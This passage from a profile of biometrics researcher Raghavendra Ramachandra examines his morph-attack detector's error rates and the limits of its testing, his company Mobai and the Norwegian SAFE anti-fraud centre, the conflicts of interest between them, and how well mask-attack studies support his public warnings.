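Here *T* contains the model's features for the squares, *W* is a table of the model's original, frozen weights, and *α* is a constant. *A* and *B* are trainable tables, kept narrow so that the correction is small. Changing a full table of 1,000 by 1,000 would mean learning a million numbers, but two tables of 1,000 by 8 have only 16,000. The numbers for each square then rescale and shift that square's features, so an irregular patch of skin can influence the result even if the rest of the face looks normal. Training adjusts about 2% of the model's 427 million parameters, and checking a photo takes 13 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

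The filter seems to be the most important part. On development data, the equal error rate was 4.9% for the full method, 6.1% without the gated corrections, and 15.8% without the filter and everything that depends on it. At a setting that missed 1% of morphs, the version without the corrections had a lower false alarm rate than the full method, 11.8% against 18.6%.

Ramachandra made morphs from four public photo collections with the same seven methods. He trained R-FLoRA on one collection, used a second to choose the settings, and tested on the other two:

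| Trained on | Tested on | Equal error rate | False alarms at 5% missed morphs | False alarms at 1% missed morphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERET | FRLL | 7.1% | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| FRGC | FRLL | 4.0% | 4.6% | 16.6% |
| FERET | MS40 | 15.3% | 29.3% | 42.7% |
| FRGC | MS40 | 20.2% | 40.2% | 55.8% |

R-FLoRA had a lower equal error rate than all the existing detectors in every test, though when it was trained on FRGC and tested on MS40, its lead over the runner-up (21.7%) was within the margin of error. Some of the comparisons are doubtful. One existing detector had equal error rates of 57% to 67%, worse than guessing, which suggests that it was badly set up. Two others have identical results for every training collection, so Ramachandra may not have retrained them.

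The comparison shows how fragile these detectors can be. Zhang, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) designed one of them to cope with unknown attacks and described it in *Generalized Single-Image-Based Morphing Attack Detection Using Deep Representations from Vision Transformer*. Its equal error rate on FRLL was 15% after training on FERET but 43% after training on FRGC.

R-FLoRA was tested on new people and new cameras, but all seven morphing methods in the test were also in the training data, so the results don't show how well it detects new kinds of morph. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) cites a finding by Colbois and colleagues that detectors tuned to one kind of morph often do badly on others.

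All the photos were also digital. Ramachandra argues that many countries now accept only digital photos, but acknowledges that handling printed and scanned photos would need further work. His tests with blurred photos suggest that this work could be difficult. Mild blur raised the equal error rate on FRLL from 4.0% to 8.7%, and the next level of blur raised it to 22.7%.

### What a passport office would see

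Morphs are presumably rare among passport applications, and this makes even a fairly accurate detector hard to use. In an invented example, an office receives one million applications, of which 100 contain morphs, and its detector has an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 10%:

- morphs caught: 95% of 100 = 95
- false alarms: 10% of 999,900 = 99,990

The office therefore gets 100,085 alarms, of which only 95, or about one in 1,050, are morphs. It can't reject everyone the detector flags, because nearly all of them are honest. If an officer spent five minutes on each alarm, the checks would take about 8,300 hours a year, or roughly five full-time jobs. A large passport agency could afford that. But morphs are often hard for people to spot too, and with so many genuine photos to check for each morph, the officers would probably approve some of the 95.

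With R-FLoRA set to miss 5% of morphs, the same office would get about 46,000 to 402,000 false alarms, depending on which row of the table best matched its own photos. To find out, it would have to test the detector on its own applications before choosing a threshold. Accepting more missed morphs would help only somewhat, since R-FLoRA's false-alarm rate was still between 3% and 31% when it missed 10%.

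A more dependable solution is for the passport office to photograph applicants itself, so that nobody can submit a morph. This wouldn't help with passports already in circulation, many of which are valid for ten years, so border gates would still need differential detection for a decade after the last office stopped accepting applicants' own photos.

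## Company, committees, the SAFE centre and public warnings, 2017 to 2026

Ramachandra co-founded Mobai, a company that sells face verification for uses such as enrolling bank customers online. Unlike a passport office, which can photograph applicants itself, a bank that enrols customers this way receives only what the customer's phone sends.

### Mobai

According to Biometric Update's *Mobai secures $2.8M in seed funding for more secure face biometrics*, Ramachandra and two other NTNU professors, Raja and Busch, founded Mobai in 2019 with Brage Strand, the chief executive, and Martin Stokkenes, the chief technology officer. Stokkenes had already worked with the three professors on smartphone login.

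Mobai sells online software, mainly to closely regulated businesses such as banks. The software compares faces and checks for fakes, including deepfakes. Mobai raised 30 million kroner, about $2.8 million, in its seed round. The investors included the investment firm TD Veen and Patrick Pichette, a former Google and Twitter executive.

One of Mobai's selling points is that it can compare faces while the data stays encrypted. Face recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers. Someone who steals an unprotected list may be able to reconstruct a likeness from it, and the victim can't change their face as they would a password. Ordinary encryption protects the list in storage, but the system has to decrypt it for every comparison. Homomorphic encryption avoids this step by letting a computer do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers.

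In a simplified example, the stored face is (0.6, 0.8), the new selfie is (0.8, 0.6), and the comparison score is the sum of the products:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

The server multiplies and adds the encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted 0.96, which only the holder of the key can read. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, and arithmetic on encrypted numbers is much slower than on unencrypted ones. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority published a report on Mobai's use of the method in 2025. Encryption doesn't stop presentation attacks, because a mask gets the same score with or without it, so Mobai still needs liveness detection.

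### SALT

In late 2021, Mobai announced €2.8 million in funding for a project called SALT (Secure privacy-preserving Authentication using faciaL biometrics to proTect your identity). Biometric Update's *€2.8M funding for startup Mobai's biometric data protection project* lists the partners as NTNU, the Belgian university KU Leuven, the bank SpareBank 1 Østlandet and Vipps BankID, whose digital ID had 4.3 million users in Norway. The universities took on the technical and legal questions, and the banking partners took on integration.

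The project aimed to improve face recognition, attack detection, image quality checks and the protection of stored face data. Strand wanted to go beyond comparing a selfie with a photo the user has stored on a device, and to bring the trust people place in electronic passports to online services. A passport's chip holds a photo with the issuing state's digital signature, so an impostor can't simply replace it. But the signed photo can still be a morph, and NTNU includes morph detection among SALT's aims.

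Ramachandra's CV lists him as co-principal investigator and NTNU's contact point from 2022 to 2026 for SALT, a project funded by the Research Council of Norway. He therefore represented the university in a project with his own company.

### Norway's public digital ID

In 2026 Mobai and the Norwegian company Commfides won a contract from Digdir, the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, to supply the identity checks for people registering for MinID. This government digital ID gives access to tax records, health appointments and municipal services. The user photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the software checks that the selfie shows a live person, according to Biometric Update's *Mobai face biometrics, liveness selected for Norway's public sector digital ID*. Mobai already supplied this technology for issuing the ID in person.

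Digdir rated the bid's quality exceptional and ranked it first on price and the plan for introducing the system. This is better evidence than the company's own marketing, because large international suppliers took part in the tender. But Biometric Update doesn't give a missed-attack rate (APCER) or a false-alarm rate (BPCER), so it is hard to tell how well the system would detect a mask.

### Committees, editing and awards

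Ramachandra also reviews, edits and sits on committees. Most of the evidence for this comes from his CV alone:

| Role | Years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Editor in ISO/IEC SC 37, representing Standards Norway | not given | CV only |
| Scientific expert for ANR, France's national research agency | since 2018 | CV only |
| Member of doctoral examination committees in India, Germany and the Netherlands | since 2017 | CV only |
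| Programme, area or session chair at conferences including BTAS 2018, IJCB 2022 to 2025 and WACV 2025 | 2015 to 2025 | CV only |
| Programme chair of the Norwegian Biometrics Laboratory's annual workshop | 2015 and 2019 | CV only |
| Guest editor at the journal *IET Biometrics* | 2021 | NTNU's publication list |

SC 37, the biometrics subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, produced ISO/IEC 30107-3, which defines APCER and BPCER. An editor on such a committee maintains the draft of a standard and adds the changes members have agreed on. The CV doesn't name the standard Ramachandra edits. It also doesn't show which of the three kinds of chair he held at each conference. A programme chair helps run paper selection for a whole conference, while a session chair may only introduce speakers for an hour or two.

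He has reviewed for nine journals, including *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, which later published R-FLoRA. With Naser Damer, Raja and Ajita Rattani, he guest-edited a special issue of *IET Biometrics* on presentation attacks, which followed a 2020 conference workshop. He also edited the book *AI and Deep Learning in Biometric Security* (2021) with Gaurav Jaswal and Vivek Kanhangad.

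His CV lists 12 doctoral students at NTNU from 2014 to 2022 and five postdoctoral researchers from 2017 to 2022. It doesn't distinguish students he supervised from those he co-supervised, though his NTNU page mentions both. The number who finished is unclear. The CV also lists 17 master's and 11 bachelor's theses from 2012 to 2019.

It lists seven best-paper awards between 2015 and 2023 but does not give the titles of the winning papers. Three of the awards came from one conference, Computer Vision and Image Processing (CVIP). One of the two awards from 2019 came from the International Workshop on Biometrics and Forensics, where his group presented a study of silicone masks that year.

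### Two papers on European policy

Ramachandra belongs to the European Association for Biometrics and has co-signed two of its policy papers, both published in *IET Biometrics*. The first, from 2021, has 15 authors and responds to a list of 14 common misunderstandings about biometrics that the European Data Protection Supervisor (the EU's privacy watchdog) and Spain's data protection agency published in 2020. The list includes the beliefs that biometrics is accurate, that it suits everyone and that nobody can circumvent it.

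Ramachandra's own research supports the supervisor on circumvention, since his group's finger-vein sensor accepted about nine in ten printed fakes when it had no liveness detection. The list also includes the belief that nobody can reconstruct the original feature from stored biometric data. Ramachandra made a similar claim in 2016 about the databases in the FIDELITY passport project. The two positions may be compatible, because the supervisor was writing about biometric systems in general, while FIDELITY worked on protected storage meant to prevent reconstruction.

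The second paper, from 2023, has 48 authors and concerns travel in the Schengen area, where European countries have abolished routine checks at their shared borders. Several of these countries had brought checks back because of migration, terrorism and the pandemic. The association asked its members how biometrics could help reopen the borders, and the paper also discusses the legal limits and the effects on fundamental rights. Because both papers have so many authors, neither is good evidence of Ramachandra's own view on any particular point.

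### The SAFE centre

The Secure Anti-Fraud Excellence Centre (SAFE) at NTNU in Gjøvik started in February 2026 with 50 million kroner, about $5.2 million, for five years. Biometric Update's *Mobai joins Norway's new digital fraud research center* names three funders: NTNU, the savings-bank foundation Sparebankstiftelsen Hedmark and SpareBank 1 Østlandet, which was also a partner in SALT. Norway's financial supervisor reported that the country lost a record 1.2 billion kroner to fraud in 2024, twice as much as in 2022. The centre's annual budget of about 10 million kroner is less than 1% of that loss.

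Karianne Tung, Norway's minister of digitalisation, officially opened the centre on 10 August 2026. NTNU's *News and Events* reports that the guests saw demonstrations of face masks and other tools for attacking biometric systems.

NTNU's *Secure Anti-Fraud Excellence (SAFE) Centre* divides the research into three areas:

- Biometrics covers the detection of fakes. It includes presentation attacks and also injection attacks, in which someone feeds a false image or video into the system behind the camera. For example, a fraudster might replace a phone's camera feed with a deepfake. A detector that looks for paper, a screen or a mask in front of the lens may then find nothing wrong.
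- Socio-technical research examines how technology, institutions and people create opportunities for bank fraud.
- Cognitive research tries to work out a user's intentions before and during login, to detect manipulation, uncertainty or coercion.

Cognitive research addresses a kind of fraud that Ramachandra's detectors can't stop. If a caller persuades a pensioner to move her savings to a "safe account", even a perfect attack detector would let the payment through, because the face in front of the camera is live and belongs to her.

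NTNU's *Biometrics* lists the biometrics programme's work on faces, fingerprints, finger veins, voices, typing and mouse movements. The programme also studies fairness between demographic groups and generates synthetic faces, which researchers can use when real photos are too few or too sensitive.

Sources differ on Ramachandra's position at the centre. His CV lists him as principal investigator and director, and Biometric Update reported at the launch that he would lead the centre. But according to NTNU's *People*, Peggy Lill Sandbekken, who directs the university's Center for Cyber and Information Security, is responsible for overall coordination and partnerships, while Ramachandra leads the technical coordination of the research. NTNU's description is probably more reliable on the current arrangement, since it comes from the centre itself and separates the two jobs. In the CV, "director"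 may refer to scientific leadership, or it may reflect an earlier plan.

### A founder on both sides

Ramachandra coordinates SAFE's technical work and co-founded Mobai, one of the centre's partners. NTNU's *Partners* lists the company beside the bank and the foundation. Biometric Update describes Mobai as the centre's main biometric technology partner and reports that it will provide its authentication and liveness technology, but doesn't include it among the funders, so its support may be in kind.

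University researchers often start companies, and the partnership could bring SAFE's results into products quickly, but it also creates a conflict of interest. SAFE has a biometric test centre, and Ramachandra's technical coordination covers its testing. If the centre tested Mobai's software or a competitor's, he would have a personal interest in the result. If he still owns shares in Mobai, he could have a similar interest in whether SAFE researched and published an attack that worked on its product. Biometric Update doesn't mention his current stake.

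SAFE's pages on its partners, people and research don't give a rule for handling this conflict, though NTNU may have general rules on employees' outside interests that apply. It would be useful for SAFE to require that someone with no stake in Mobai run any test involving the company or its competitors, and to commit to publishing all the results.

### Warnings about masks

In autumn 2026 Ramachandra warned the public about face masks. On 22 September the Norwegian news site ABC Nyheter published an article by Johnsen (2026), *Svindlere kopierer ansiktet ditt* ("Fraudsters copy your face"). According to the article, criminals used to wear masks to hide their own identity and now wear them to steal someone else's. In it, an NTNU professor calls the contest between attackers and detectors a cat-and-mouse game.

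Forskning.no's *Ansiktsmasker kan true din digitale sikkerhet* (2026) ("Face masks can threaten your digital security") followed on 3 October. In it, Ramachandra warns that lifelike masks can fool systems from mobile phones to access control, and the introduction quotes a professor as saying that many recognition systems will struggle. Ramachandra also says that banks and passport controls have good reasons for using biometrics. NTNU produced and paid for the article, and one of its communications advisers wrote it.

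In Poland, Benchmark.pl's *Kominiarki wracają. Mogą oszukać systemy biometryczne* (2026) ("Balaclavas are back. They can fool biometric systems") cites NTNU for the claim that nylon masks are cheaper and easier to get than silicone ones. All three articles use pictures by the same NTNU communications adviser and probably draw on the same NTNU material, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. Ramachandra had given a similar warning in his earlier interview about finger veins with Norwegian SciTech News, where he said of fooling identification systems with masks and fake passports that "it's easy and it happens".

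Ramachandra has a commercial interest in the subject, because Mobai sells software meant to detect such attacks. That is a good reason to check the warning against the experiments, though it doesn't make the warning wrong.

He doesn't seem to have spoken publicly about risks from AI beyond identity fraud. These articles are about fraud, and the outreach section of his NTNU page lists only conference talks and posters, none with a title about wider AI risks. He may have discussed them elsewhere.

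### What the experiments support

An attacker can break into an account with a mask only if the attack detector accepts the mask as a live face and the comparison software finds it similar enough to the victim.

In *Custom Silicone Face Masks*, Raghavendra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) presented custom-made silicone masks to two commercial face recognition systems, VeriLook and FaceVACS, to see how vulnerable the systems were. They also built a new dataset, CSMAD-Mobile, and used it to measure how well five standard kinds of hand-designed image features detected the masks. The commercial systems and the detectors are now at least seven years old, so the study is a poor guide to how well a current phone or banking app would resist such masks.

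For their 2025 paper *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, including Ramachandra, bought 28 masks from a seller on Etsy, an online marketplace. The seller prints a photo of a face onto stretchy nylon, which takes the shape of the wearer's head. The researchers filmed 25 people and three mannequins in the masks with an iPhone 11 Pro, which gave 51,218 attack images. For comparison, they took 3,760 images from selfie videos of 100 people without masks.

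They then ran five existing detectors, none of which they had trained on the nylon masks. Each detector came in four versions, trained on different combinations of public photo collections, and the results are averages over the four. The table shows the results for masks worn on the front of the head:

| Detector | Equal error rate, person | False alarms at 5% missed masks, person | Equal error rate, mannequin | False alarms at 5% missed masks, mannequin |
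|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 29.5% |
| DGUA | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 41.7% |
| LMFD | 12.6% | 16.5% | 12.5% | 16.1% |
| GACD | 17.4% | 32.6% | 20.0% | 32.5% |

The best detectors did well on a kind of attack that was new to them. When set to catch 95% of the masks worn by people, CF wrongly rejected about one honest user in 50. LMFD would have rejected one in six, too many for a bank to accept. The claim that "many" systems will struggle is therefore reasonable if many resemble the weaker detectors, but the study doesn't show what commercial apps use. Manasa and colleagues found that existing methods detect the masks "with promising accuracy", which is more reassuring than the headlines.

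Some versions failed completely, which is not apparent from the averages. CF's average false-alarm rate for mannequins was 29.5%, with a standard deviation of 40.7 percentage points. Three versions at about 6% and one at about 100% would produce these figures, so one version probably rejected nearly every honest user. When the researchers allowed 10% of masks through, CF's average fell to 4.8%. A company that bought such a detector would need to test its own copy, because the training data can matter as much as the method.

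The dataset also has limited variety despite its 51,218 images, because each video supplied five of them and the same 28 masks appear throughout. All 100 people without masks were Asian, while the masks showed Asian, African and Caucasian faces, and 26 of the 28 masks were male. Some of the measured difference between real faces and masks could therefore come from demographics.

A more important gap is that Manasa and colleagues tested only the detectors, not how often a nylon mask matches the person printed on it. Stretching the fabric over someone else's nose and cheekbones may distort the printed face. Using invented figures, if a detector missed 5% of masks and 60% of those matched the victim, 3% of attempts would succeed, and ten independent attempts would have about a 26% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts with the same mask aren't independent, but limiting the number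 of tries would still help.

The results also don't apply directly to every phone. The detectors used ordinary colour pictures, the kind a banking app gets from a selfie camera. Apple's Face ID, which unlocks iPhones, also uses infrared light to measure depth. Finding out whether a nylon mask can unlock an iPhone would take a separate experiment.
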